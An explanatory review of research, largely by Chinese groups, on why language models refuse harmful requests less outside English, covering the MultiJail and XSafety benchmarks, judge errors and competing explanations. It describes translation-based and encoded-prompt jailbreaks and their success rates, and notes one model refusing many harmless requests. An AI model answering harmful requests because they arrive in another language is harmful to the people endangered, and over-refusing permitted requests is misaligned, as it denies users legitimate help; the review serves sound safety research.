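# Why language models refuse less outside English: the explanations in Chinese jailbreak research

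## The finding to be explained: fewer refusals outside English

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns languages and knowledge from a huge amount of text, most of it from the web. After pretraining alone, the model will continue nearly any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers therefore train it further, and the part of this later training that teaches it to decline harmful requests is called safety training. Usually, people or other models write good answers or rank several answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. When safety training works, the model responds to a harmful request with a refusal, a short statement that it will not help, sometimes with a reason or a pointer to better help.

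Language models usually refuse plainly worded harmful requests in English, but they do so less reliably in many other languages. A question that would be refused in English may get an answer in Bengali or Swahili, even without any clever prompting. The refusal gap is the difference between how often a model refuses harmful requests in English, or another language with plenty of text, and how often it refuses them in a given other language. Two papers from Chinese groups measured this gap in 2023, and researchers in China and elsewhere have disagreed about its cause since.

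### How much text a language has

Most work on the subject sorts languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the pretraining text for most models. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. German, Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese are high-resource; Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Thai are medium-resource; and Bengali, Urdu, Swahili and Javanese are low-resource.

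The label "low-resource" has little to do with how many people speak a language. Bengali is low-resource, though it has some 285 million native speakers by the figure Deng and colleagues use. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024), which adopts the same cut-offs, reports that over 90% of the world's 7,000 or more languages are low-resource and that together they have 1.2 billion speakers.

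The tiers also don't show exactly what a particular model was trained on. Chinese is high-resource on the web, but Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) note in *All Languages Matter* that it made up 0.13% of the pretraining data of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, compared with 89.70% for English.

### Two benchmarks from 2023

Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items for comparing models) of 315 harmful prompts. Fifteen come from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, and the other 300 come from prompts that Anthropic collected from people trying to provoke harmful answers. Native speakers translated each prompt into nine languages, three from each tier, and other native speakers checked a sample of the translations. The team then gave every prompt, with nothing added, to two OpenAI models, ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. They recorded the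 unsafe rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer.

ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 0.63% in English and 10.19% on average in the nine other languages. GPT-4's rates were 0.95% and 5.96%. The table below gives the rates by language, in percent, with separate columns for invalid responses (irrelevant or incoherent answers).

| Language | Tier | ChatGPT unsafe | ChatGPT invalid | GPT-4 unsafe | GPT-4 invalid |
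|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | high | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Chinese | high | 2.22 | 0.00 | 3.49 | 0.00 |
| Italian | high | 2.86 | 0.32 | 2.54 | 0.32 |
| Vietnamese | high | 7.94 | 1.27 | 4.76 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | medium | 6.03 | 0.32 | 3.49 | 1.27 |
| Korean | medium | 9.84 | 1.59 | 3.81 | 0.63 |
| Thai | medium | 18.10 | 2.54 | 5.08 | 0.95 |
| Bengali | low | 28.25 | 8.25 | 12.70 | 4.13 |
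| Swahili | low | 7.94 | 0.32 | 6.35 | 1.59 |
| Javanese | low | 8.57 | 11.43 | 11.43 | 13.33 |

Excluding English, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate rose from 4.34% in high-resource languages to 11.32% in medium-resource and 14.92% in low-resource ones. GPT-4's rose from 3.60% to 4.13% to 10.16%. Deng and colleagues interpret this as roughly a threefold risk for people who write in a low-resource language. For ChatGPT, however, much of the increase comes from Bengali. Without it, the low-resource average drops to about 8.3%, which is below the medium-resource average. High-resource Vietnamese also has the same rate as low-resource Swahili. GPT-4's pattern depends less on Bengali, since its low-resource average is still about 8.9% without it.

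The English baseline is also very small, since an unsafe rate of 0.63% on 315 prompts is two unsafe answers. Any statement that a language is "so many times worse than English" therefore depends on those two answers, and it is safer to compare the rates in percentage points.

The size of the measured gap depends heavily on the prompts. Before building the full benchmark, the team tested ChatGPT on only the fifteen deliberately difficult prompts from the GPT-4 report, machine-translated into 30 languages. The average unsafe rate rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. The team also combined each MultiJail prompt with a well-known English jailbreak text, written to talk a model out of its safety training. ChatGPT's unsafe rate then jumped to 72.06% in English and 80.92% in other languages, with little difference among the three resource tiers. The increase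 from high-resource to low-resource languages therefore applies to plain requests, and language hardly matters once a jailbreak text has overcome the refusal.

XSafety, Wang and colleagues' benchmark, is larger and covers more kinds of behaviour. It has 2,800 items in each of ten languages, 200 for each of 14 kinds of safety problem. The items for 13 of these come from a Chinese test set, from which the team removed items tied to Chinese places and culture. The rest come from an English test of common sense about physical danger. Professional translators corrected Google Translate's drafts in two rounds. The team chose very widely spoken languages, so only Bengali is low-resource by the Common Crawl cut-offs.

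ChatGPT gave unsafe responses to 1.0% of the English items and 15.9% on average in the other nine languages. For Google's PaLM-2, the rates were 10.3% and 18.7%. ChatGPT's rate was therefore about nine points lower than PaLM-2's in English, but less than three points lower in the other languages.

Of the two open models in the test, LLaMA-2-Chat went from 14.6% to 23.6% and Vicuna from 6.0% to 33.4%. Wang and colleagues conclude that LLaMA-2-Chat is the safer of the two outside English. That conclusion depends on Arabic and Bengali, where Vicuna did very badly and LLaMA-2-Chat has no figures. Across the seven languages with figures for both models, the averages are nearly equal, at 23.6% for LLaMA-2-Chat and about 23.2% for Vicuna.

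ChatGPT did worst in Bengali (37.4%), Japanese (21.0%) and Hindi (18.3%). Wang and colleagues observe that the most unsafe languages are generally those with the least pretraining data, though the fit is loose. ChatGPT's data mix is not public, but in the mix of its predecessor GPT-3, French and German had the largest shares after English (1.82% and 1.47%) and Arabic had 0.03%. ChatGPT nonetheless did worse in French (13.7%) and German (14.7%) than in Arabic (9.2%). An explanation based only on the amount of text in a language has to account for these cases.

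XSafety's scores also reflect things other than refusal. Many of its items are remarks or opinions that call for a tactful answer rather than a refusal. ChatGPT did worst in the physical danger category, a multiple-choice test that requires knowing, for instance, that antifreeze is an unsafe way to keep warm. A wrong choice there may only show that the model lacks that knowledge in the language being tested. XSafety is therefore closer to a measure of safe behaviour in general, and MultiJail measures the refusal gap more directly.

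### How researchers measure the gap, and what can distort it

Both teams took a prompt in, say, Hindi or Thai, collected the model's answer, translated it into English with Google Translate, and asked a second language model to judge the translation. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4 label each answer safe, unsafe or invalid. Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether each response was safe, yes or no. This method scales to tens of thousands of answers without the expense of human judges who read ten languages. However, the judge or the translation can be wrong, and the categories can be poorly chosen.

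In their trial run, Deng and colleagues compared the labels from their automatic judge, GPT-4, with those of human annotators, who also read the answers in translation, and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) Wang and colleagues' check was more informative because they broke it down by language. Two annotators labelled 4,000 answers from ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 in eight languages. On ChatGPT's answers, the automatic judge agreed with them 94.8% of the time in English and 86.2% in Hindi.

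The automatic judge put ChatGPT's unsafe rate in Hindi at 13.6%, while human labellers put it at 9.3%. In English the figures were 2.0% and 2.3%. The gap between English and Hindi was therefore 11.6 points by the judge's labels and 7.0 by the human ones, so about two fifths of the judge's gap came from its errors. For LLaMA-2, the humans found slightly more unsafe answers than the judge in every language, and the English–Hindi gap was 24.7 points by their labels, compared with 23.7 by the judge's. A weak judge can evidently make the gap look wider or narrower than it is, and only human labels in the language concerned can show which.

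The choice of judge matters even more for the absolute rate of unsafe responses. When Wang and colleagues used Claude-3 and Gemini as judges, the models labelled 85.1% and 44.8% of ChatGPT's responses unsafe, compared with 7.7% for the human judges. They also checked 100 answers on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 disagreed as judges, and found that ChatGPT was right on 76, mostly because GPT-4 had flagged harmless answers. The MultiJail figures also rely on GPT-4 as the judge, but with a different prompt and a good kappa, so this result doesn't invalidate them. Still, rates from the two benchmarks are hard to compare with each other, and comparisons between languages within one benchmark are more trustworthy.

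How the prompts were translated made little difference. When Deng and colleagues replaced the human translations in MultiJail with machine translations, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate outside English rose from 10.19% to 11.15%. A poor translation could raise the rate by obscuring the harmful meaning, so that the model doesn't refuse, or lower it by garbling the request so badly that no useful answer is possible. The net effect was about one percentage point for these prompts in these nine languages. It could be different in languages that translation software handles worse than Bengali or Javanese.

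A model may also reply to a harmful Bengali prompt with a jumble of words, which neither refuses the request nor helps anyone do harm. A count with only two categories misleads wherever it puts such an answer. If every answer that isn't harmful counts as safe, a model looks safer the worse its Bengali is. If every answer that isn't a refusal counts as unsafe, a model that writes nonsense looks dangerous.

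Deng and colleagues' results for open models show how much invalid answers can distort comparisons between languages. Vicuna, which had no specific safety training, gave harmful answers to 57.14% of the English prompts and only 23.49% of the Bengali ones. If every answer were counted as either harmful or safe, Vicuna would look much safer in Bengali, but 74.60% of its Bengali answers were invalid. Among the valid answers, about 60% were harmful in English and 93% in Bengali. Llama2-chat had the lowest average unsafe rate outside English of any model they tested, 2.82%, but 22.47% of its responses were invalid, rising to 44.44% in Thai. The team says it is hard to tell how much of the low unsafe rate is due to safety.

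ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave far fewer invalid responses, averaging under 3% outside English, though both passed 11% in Javanese. Even for these models, "safe" covers both refusals and any coherent answer with no harmful content, including one from a model that half understood the question. An unsafe rate of 10% therefore does not imply a refusal rate of 90%.

More recent work addresses this problem. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which measures the gap between English and Somali in open models, sorts answers into three classes and has a native Somali speaker check a sample of the automatic judge's labels. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) goes further. It argues that free-form answers in languages a model can barely write confuse safety with failed grammar, so it compares the probabilities the model assigns to fixed alternatives. This avoids garbled answers, but it tests the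 model's preference rather than what a user would read.

### The gap in models of 2025 and 2026

The 2023 percentages describe models that OpenAI, Google and Meta have since replaced several times. In a small later check, Wang and colleagues ran part of XSafety on Claude-3 and Gemini in four languages. Claude-3 gave unsafe responses to 6.2% of the items in English, 15.5% in Chinese, 18.5% in Hindi and 17.1% in Bengali. For Gemini, the figures were 8.6%, 14.6%, 13.5% and 15.3%. Both models still gave more unsafe responses outside English, but Bengali no longer stood out, and Chinese was about as bad.

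The gap also appears in open models, whose weights anyone can download and study. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measures responses to harmful and harmless requests separately, to check whether the models just follow instructions worse in low-resource languages. The models refuse harmful requests less as the resource tier drops, and in low-resource languages they often answer them while still answering harmless ones. One of the models is Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model from 2024, so the result applies more to the kind of model whose internals researchers can study than to the newest open releases.

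Papers from the second half of 2026 still treat the problem as unresolved. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes the gap as most acute in models built around lower-resource languages, and studies Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major languages of India. This is a little surprising, since one might expect such a model to have had more attention in those languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) warns that speakers of the least-resourced languages may get systematically weaker safety protections.

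The evidence on commercial models is less clear. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that translation alone was ineffective against ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok in four languages of southern and eastern Africa, although the versions tested included older and smaller ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Developers report high rates of safe responses, but their tests leave out the languages where the problem was worst. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports tests with harmful requests in English, French, Mandarin Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Korean, none of which is a low-resource language. The bare model avoided helping with the harm in 94.67% of responses. The figure was 99.53% on Anthropic's consumer site, where the company puts standing safety instructions before the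 user's text.

Anthropic pools the seven languages into one number, which hides the gap but still limits how large it could be. If each language had the same number of prompts and every failure occurred in one language, that language would have failed on about 3.3% of its prompts on the consumer site. For the bare model, the figure would be 37%, which rules out very little. Anthropic also grades strictly and traces most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against its previous model to one topic, illegal drugs, which suggests that subject matter affects that shortfall more than language does.

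A third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model, reports minimal differences across the same seven languages (under the heading *Section 8*). If that is right, the best commercial models have nearly closed the gap in high- and medium-resource languages. These figures don't show whether the same is true for Bengali, Swahili or Javanese.

The industry still regards the matter as open. The Frontier Model Forum, which the large AI developers set up, says in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can degrade outside English, particularly in lower-resource languages and in prompts that mix languages. The brief cites a joint exercise in which Singapore's AI Safety Institute and partner bodies from three other continents and the Pacific translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten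 languages to test models' safeguards.

The finding has changed since 2023. The difference in refusals between English and other languages is now clear in the open models that researchers can examine, but probably small in leading commercial models for the languages their developers report on. Almost all the evidence about causes comes from the open models.

### The Chinese groups and their three explanations

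Few of the papers come from a single place, so a group counts as Chinese here if at least one member works for a company, laboratory or university from mainland China, even if that person is based elsewhere. Deng and colleagues qualify through DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research arm, although the authors work at its Singapore office. Deng was on a joint doctoral programme with Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and the paper's other affiliations are Hupan Lab in Hangzhou and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Wang and colleagues qualify through Tencent AI Lab, where Wang was an intern from the Chinese University of Hong Kong. One co-author came from that university's separate campus in Shenzhen. A paper with authors only in Hong Kong or only in Singapore would not count.

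Groups of this kind have put forward three explanations of the refusal gap.

- Imbalanced safety data: developers do most of their safety training in English, so the model has had few lessons in refusing in other languages.
- Mismatched generalization: the ability to understand and answer a request spreads to more languages than the habit of refusing does, even though the model acquired both mostly from English.
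- English-centred processing: the model handles other languages internally through representations closest to English, and a request that arrives there in distorted form sets off refusal less reliably.

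## First explanation: too little safety data outside English

Deng and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that a language model learns its languages and its refusals at different times and from different material. Pretraining lets the model read and answer a question in Thai, but most work on safety training has concentrated on English, so that training does not properly regulate what the model can do in Thai. Wang and colleagues similarly write that most safety data is in English, and that developers need to do safety training in other languages to match what the underlying model can already do in them. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) of Brown University likewise blamed "linguistic inequality of safety training data" for GPT-4's failures in languages such as Zulu.

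Safety training makes preferred answers more likely. If nearly all the training prompts are in English, the model is rewarded for refusing harmful requests in English but rarely trained on Bengali ones, so its refusals in Bengali are mostly a by-product of the English training. The strongest version of this explanation is that Bengali itself poses no special difficulty, and that the model would refuse about as well in Bengali as in English if it had as much safety training in Bengali.

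Wang and colleagues claim that too little English safety training carries over to other languages. They point out that ChatGPT gives safe answers to most non-English prompts although most of its safety data is in English, so some of the training must carry over. Neither Chinese team claims that this training is useless in other languages.

### Why safety data would be mostly English

The *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes where OpenAI's safety data came from. Most of the prompts came from user traffic, with users' consent. OpenAI added prompts from testers it had asked to provoke bad behaviour, prompts written by models, and prompts from other datasets. Human trainers wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. For part of the training, GPT-4 graded refusals against a written rubric. The sample rubric in the card defines one kind of refusal as an apology starting with "I", such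 as "I'm sorry". If a company's users, trainers and testers mostly write English, this process will produce mostly English safety data, even if nobody intends it to.

In a footnote in the card, OpenAI states that most of the pretraining data and of "our alignment data" is in English, and that it designed, built and tested its safety measures primarily in English. It reports some evidence that the measures generalize to other languages, but says it had not tested this robustly. OpenAI's own account therefore supports the data explanation, at least for GPT-4.

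Three years later, open safety datasets are still heavily English-centred, according to *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026). The ETH Zurich team gives several reasons. Recruiting native speakers for such unpleasant work is slow and expensive, and expert human testing rarely reaches low-resource languages at scale. Machine translation is cheaper, but it keeps the English context and misses local harms, such as a regional extremist movement or a slur that only one community uses. Developers might use a language model to write or translate the examples, but safety data has to contain harmful requests, and models with good safety training in English often refuse to produce them.

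### Share of pretraining text and share of safety data

This explanation is about how much safety data a language has, but most of the evidence in the two 2023 papers is about how much pretraining text it has.

Researchers can estimate the language mix of pretraining data. Wang and colleagues give a breakdown by language for LLaMA-2 and use GPT-3's for ChatGPT. They assumed that 30% of PaLM-2's data was non-English, because the figure for Google's earlier PaLM was 22% and PaLM-2 had more. Nobody outside the companies can make a similar estimate for safety data, because developers do not usually publish its language mix. OpenAI's "majority" could mean 55% or 99%, and the footnote has no figures for Chinese, Hindi or any other language. Neuwinger and colleagues have released an open corpus of more than a million validated prompts with stated coverage of 44 languages, but it is a resource for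 future training and doesn't show what went into existing commercial models.

The resource tiers do not fill this gap, since they measure only a language's share of web text. When the unsafe rate rises from high-resource to low-resource languages, as it did on MultiJail, the data explanation must also assume that safety data becomes scarce roughly as web text does. That is plausible, because a language with few web pages probably also has few people writing prompts to chatbots and few contractors ranking the answers. But a model will also understand such a language less well, and the tiers can't separate that effect from the effect of missing safety data. The tiers also differ between papers. Yong and colleagues, who use a different measure of available data, place Bengali in the middle tier and Hindi and Arabic in the top one, each a tier higher than in Deng and colleagues' scheme.

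Comparisons between models from one developer are ambiguous in the same way. On MultiJail, GPT-4 was no safer than ChatGPT in English but clearly safer on average in the other languages. OpenAI may have added safety data in those languages, or GPT-4 may have been better at them, so that its English safety training carried over more.

Chinese and Russian each made up 0.13% of LLaMA-2's pretraining text, yet Wang and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-Chat gave unsafe responses to 26.5% of the Chinese items and 17.7% of the Russian ones. The automatic judge did not create this difference, because it also appeared in the smaller sample that people labelled (40.3% and 27.3%). PaLM-2 also did worse in Chinese than in Russian (21.6% and 14.1%), but ChatGPT (8.1% and 12.5%) and Vicuna (10.6% and 16.7%) did better in Chinese, so the Chinese items are not simply harder.

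So the amount of pretraining text can't fully explain the results, and the order of the two languages depends on the model. Differences in safety data would produce this pattern. Meta might have had more Russian than Chinese safety examples, and OpenAI the reverse, but this is speculation, and other differences between the models could have the same effect. Russian is also more closely related to English than Chinese is, which might have helped LLaMA-2-Chat apply its English safety training to Russian.

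### How much of ChatGPT's English advantage carries over

Wang and colleagues' best argument for the data explanation is a comparison of ChatGPT with PaLM-2. On XSafety, ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 9.3 points lower than PaLM-2's in English but only 2.8 points lower on average in the other nine languages, about 30% of the English gap. ChatGPT's rate was about a tenth of PaLM-2's in English and 85% of it in the other languages. They suggest that OpenAI put more effort into safety, mostly in English, and conclude that developers need to work on safety in other languages directly.

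ChatGPT's lead varied widely between languages, however. It was 13.5 points in Chinese, larger than in English, and 8.9 points in Japanese, but under two points in French, German and Russian. PaLM-2 was slightly safer in Hindi and 15.5 points safer in Bengali. Bengali alone cuts ChatGPT's average lead outside English almost in half. Without it, the average is about five points, and the share of its English lead that carries over rises to 54%.

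ChatGPT's advantage grew in Chinese, which should not have happened if it came from English safety data and faded in other languages. Pretraining can't easily explain the growth either, because Chinese made up an estimated 3.45% of PaLM-2's text and only 0.10% of GPT-3's. OpenAI may have had a fair amount of Chinese safety data. Safety data could then still explain the result, but that part of the lead would not have carried over from English. Without knowing the mix of languages in its safety data, no one can tell how much of ChatGPT's safety in a language came from English training and how much from training in that language.

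The Bengali results could reflect too little safety data, but they could equally reflect a weak grasp of the language. Bengali made up less than 0.01% of GPT-3's pretraining text. If ChatGPT's Bengali was correspondingly weak, the model could have failed to recognize harmful requests or lacked the everyday knowledge that some XSafety items require, however much safety data OpenAI had collected. Comparing ChatGPT with PaLM-2 shows that a model's safety in English does not reliably predict its safety in other languages, but it can't identify the cause because the two models differ in both pretraining and safety training.

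### Does a stronger base model help?

Wang and colleagues themselves attribute LLaMA-2-Chat's supposed advantage over Vicuna outside English to pretraining. Vicuna is built on the original LLaMA, which they consider a weaker base model than LLaMA-2.

The evidence for this is weak. The two models' averages are nearly equal across the seven non-English languages with figures for both. LLaMA-2-Chat was safer only in Hindi, by 26.7 points, and Japanese, by 10.8. Vicuna was safer in Chinese, French, German, Russian and Spanish, by 15.9 points in Chinese and 1.0 in Russian. A stronger base might have helped in Hindi and Japanese, where Vicuna's rates were very high (63.2% and 39.8%), but it can't have helped much in the other five.

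The comparison also fits poorly with the data explanation. Vicuna had no specific safety training, yet it was safer than LLaMA-2-Chat in English and in five of those seven languages, probably because XSafety rewards tact and common sense as well as refusal. Since a model without such training can score higher, XSafety is an imprecise way to measure what safety data does.

### Evidence from newer models

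Neuwinger and colleagues tested open models on two sets of harmful prompts, one derived from 200 requests in the HarmBench benchmark and the other from 500 in the WildGuardMix dataset. They compared the original English prompts with versions in up to 60 languages. The table gives the unsafe rates, in percent, for six of the models.

| Model | Developer | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, translated |
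|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Google | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Allen Institute for AI | 0.0 | 13.7 | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| Apertus-70B | Swiss AI Initiative | 8.5 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta | 13.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 |

Olmo and Qwen3.5 were almost equally safe on the English HarmBench prompts, but Olmo gave harmful answers to 13.7% of the translated prompts, compared with 0.4% for Qwen3.5. Resource tiers can't account for this difference, because every developer has the same web to draw on, with the same small share of Swahili or Bengali, so it must come from something the developers did differently. Safety data is an obvious candidate, along with the choice of pretraining text and the general strength of the model. GPT-OSS achieved its low rates partly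 by refusing too much. It refused 31.8% of the harmless requests that the team had matched to the HarmBench prompts, while Qwen3.5 refused 3.5%.

Llama 3.3's results are evidence against this explanation, because a model with mostly English safety data should be safest in English, and Llama 3.3 was least safe in English on both sets. The test design may explain part of this result. The translated prompts were also reworded and had some details replaced, while the English prompts were unchanged, so a comparison within one row mixes the effect of language with the effect of wording. Comparisons down the translated columns don't have this problem.

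Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, come closer to isolating the effect of safety training. They removed the refusal mechanism from a copy of each model, then measured how much lower the original model's unsafe rate was on MultiJail. If a model's Korean is weak, that affects both versions, so the difference between them mostly reflects safety training. If the edit works less completely in some languages, however, the benefit of safety training there will look too small. The benefit was fairly even across English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. For Qwen3, a later Alibaba model, it was noticeably smaller in some of the non-English languages.

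With Llama 3.3, the benefit was slightly larger for Thai than for the other languages. Thai is also the only one of the five non-English languages that Meta officially supports for that model, and Yoon and colleagues suspect that targeted safety work explains the difference. This is a small piece of evidence for the data explanation. Thai has less web text than Chinese or Vietnamese, so a ranking by pretraining share would not have put it first. But this is only one language in one model, and official support may have brought more Thai training of every kind.

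### What the explanation predicts

None of these comparisons varies only the amount of safety data, but an experiment that did could test the explanation. Researchers could add Bengali safety examples to a model that already writes passable Bengali, without changing its pretraining. If the explanation is right, the model's refusal rate in Bengali should rise towards the English rate. The rise should be smaller in languages that received no new examples, and adding the same amount of English data should do much less for Bengali. Languages with little text on the web should respond to added safety data about as well as languages with a lot, provided the model can understand them.

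Deng and colleagues acted on this prediction by fine-tuning ChatGPT on safety examples in several languages. But *The Language Barrier* (2024) reports that safety training in lower-resource languages brought minimal improvement, and identifies pretraining as the bottleneck.

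## Second explanation: capability generalizes further than refusal

English safety training carries over only partly to other languages. According to the mismatched generalization explanation, models refuse less outside English because their ability to answer requests carries over further than their tendency to refuse harmful ones.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

The term "mismatched generalization" comes from *Jailbroken*, by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) of the University of California, Berkeley, which proposes two failure modes to explain why jailbreaks work on models that have had extensive safety training. The first is competing objectives, in which a model's capabilities conflict with its safety goals. The second is mismatched generalization, in which safety training fails to generalize to a domain where the model is capable.

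Wei and colleagues trace competing objectives to what training rewards. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, which Wei and colleagues describe as the basis of GPT-4, to give answers that people prefer. The training also penalized the model for moving far from its pretrained state and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. Training therefore trades safety against other goals, and a cleverly worded prompt can make the model favor those goals over safety. Mismatched generalization can happen without such a conflict, when a request looks so unlike the safety examples that it doesn't trigger a refusal.

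Their clearest evidence of a mismatch comes from comparing two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each gave harmful answers to 3% of plain harmful requests. The team then put the same requests into an unfamiliar written form. GPT-3.5 Turbo understood little of them, and its answers were unclear 91% of the time and harmful only 3% of the time. GPT-4 could read the new form and gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests. The more capable model was therefore more dangerous in this test, while several prompts that exploit competing objectives worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

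Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models and more data will not remove the mismatch on their own. They call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, because the companies that built the models keep them and their training private.

### The same idea applied to languages

*Jailbroken* mentions translation only in passing. Deng and colleagues took up the idea later in 2023. Their review of earlier work describes both failure modes, but they don't say which one their own results illustrate. However, they attribute the problem to safety training that fails to regulate abilities learned in pretraining. This is mismatched generalization, with languages as the domain that safety training neglects.

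The MultiJail study also used the counting method from *Jailbroken*, in which a prompt counts as a failure if any one of several versions gets a harmful answer. Counted this way across languages, ChatGPT failed on 44.76% of the MultiJail prompts, compared with 28.25% in Bengali, its worst single language. For GPT-4, the figures were 27.30% and 12.70%. The models must therefore have failed on partly different prompts in different languages. ChatGPT also did unusually badly on weapons in Bengali and on substance abuse in Thai. Refusal that spreads unevenly from English examples could leave gaps like these. But the 315 prompts are spread over 18 kinds of safety problem, so some of the unevenness is probably chance.

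This explanation and the data explanation both start from safety data that is mostly English, but they imply different fixes. If missing data is the whole problem, refusals in Swahili will stay weak until developers add Swahili safety data. If refusal generalizes too narrowly, training differently on the same data from high-resource languages could extend it to Swahili.

### Where the danger should peak

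A harmful answer requires both that the model can give one and that it doesn't refuse. Let *u* be the share of harmful requests in a language that a model could answer usefully, and *r* the share of those that it refuses. The unsafe rate is then:

unsafe rate = *u* × (1 − *r*)

In an invented example, a model can answer every harmful request in English but refuses 99% of them, so its unsafe rate is 1%. In a language it knows fairly well but in which it had little safety training, it might be able to answer 80% and refuse half of those, for an unsafe rate of 40%. In a language it barely knows, it might be able to answer 10% and refuse a tenth of those, for an unsafe rate of 9%. The unsafe rate should therefore be highest in languages the model understands well enough to help but in which it has not learned to refuse, and lower in languages it barely understands.

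The fall would be consistent with the data explanation, because a model can't give much help in a language it can't write. But it would count against the simpler idea that danger keeps rising as a language's share of web text shrinks.

An experiment in which Deng and colleagues added an English jailbreak text to prompts in different languages offers one test of this explanation. When they translated the text into each prompt's language with Google Translate, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate outside English fell from 80.92% to 58.66%. It fell most in low-resource languages and least in high-resource ones. They suggest that ChatGPT understood the translated text less completely, which accidentally prevented harmful answers.

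This fits the prediction that poor understanding of a language should protect against harm. But the harmful requests were in the same languages both times, so the experiment shows only that ChatGPT had trouble with the added text. Machine translation may also have spoiled wording that was carefully tuned in English. The translated text still kept much of its effect, since 58.66% is nearly six times the rate for the plain prompts.

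The plain MultiJail prompts are a more direct test, but ChatGPT's results can't show whether unsafe answers become rarer when a model is too weak in a language to answer coherently, because at least 88% of its answers were coherent in every language. Its unsafe rate was low in Swahili (7.94%), but almost none of its Swahili answers were invalid, so the low rate must reflect refusals or other safe responses. The smaller open models that Deng and colleagues tested did struggle to answer coherently in some languages. The table gives their average rates, in percent, excluding English from the high-resource group.

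| Model | High: unsafe | High: invalid | Medium: unsafe | Medium: invalid | Low: unsafe | Low: invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat | 2.22 | 5.71 | 4.55 | 28.57 | 1.69 | 33.12 |
| Vicuna | 40.32 | 8.36 | 42.75 | 24.87 | 28.78 | 61.80 |
| SeaLLM-v2 | 4.87 | 2.12 | 11.96 | 7.30 | 20.85 | 45.29 |

Llama2-chat shows the predicted peak in the middle, but the peak is small and depends mainly on Arabic (7.30%). Vicuna's rate also falls at the low end, but this mostly reflects weak language skills, since Vicuna had no specific safety training. SeaLLM-v2, built for Southeast Asian languages, shows no fall. In Swahili, 64.13% of its answers were invalid, yet 30.48% were harmful and only 5.40% were safe. A model that almost never refuses can give many harmful answers even in a language it usually fails to write.

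Later tests are just as mixed. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found relatively high unsafe rates in Arabic and Korean for small models that officially support many languages, and attributed them to mismatched generalization. It said the low unsafe rates in languages such as Swahili probably occur because the models fail to write coherent text. *The Language Barrier* likewise found that GPT-4's answers to harmful prompts were less relevant to the request in low-resource languages, but they were still harmful more often.

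By contrast, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* reports that Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These rates show no drop in compliance, even in languages with very little web text. But some of the answers counted as compliance may have been gibberish.

Among current open models, how the unsafe rate changes in languages with less web text depends on the developer. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, Olmo-3.1-32B had an unsafe rate of 3.0% in Chinese, 13.9% in Arabic and 25.1% in Bengali, but only 7.8% in Amharic, which has much less web text than Bengali. GPT-OSS's rate instead rose from 0.3% in Bengali to 2.3% in Amharic. Olmo may have been too weak in Amharic to give harmful help, and GPT-OSS just good enough. But the prediction fits either result unless each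 model's ability in Amharic is known, so a proper test needs to measure language ability separately from the harmful answers.

### A layer where translations come together

*LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a measure and makes the most developed recent case for mismatched generalization. The paper, by researchers at Tsinghua University and Alibaba, appeared in April 2026 and then in the ACL conference proceedings in July. It argues that a model's understanding of meaning is largely shared between languages, but that safety training works on the surface text and so stays tied to the languages of the safety data. If so, attaching refusal to the shared meaning should extend it to languages with no safety data.

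A language model processes text in steps called layers, and at each layer it computes an activation, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Researchers can treat an activation as a point in space and measure the distance between two texts. Yang and colleagues translated a set of questions into several languages and recorded each version's activation at every layer. They checked whether the points were grouped by language, with all the Swahili questions together, or by meaning, with all the translations of one question together.

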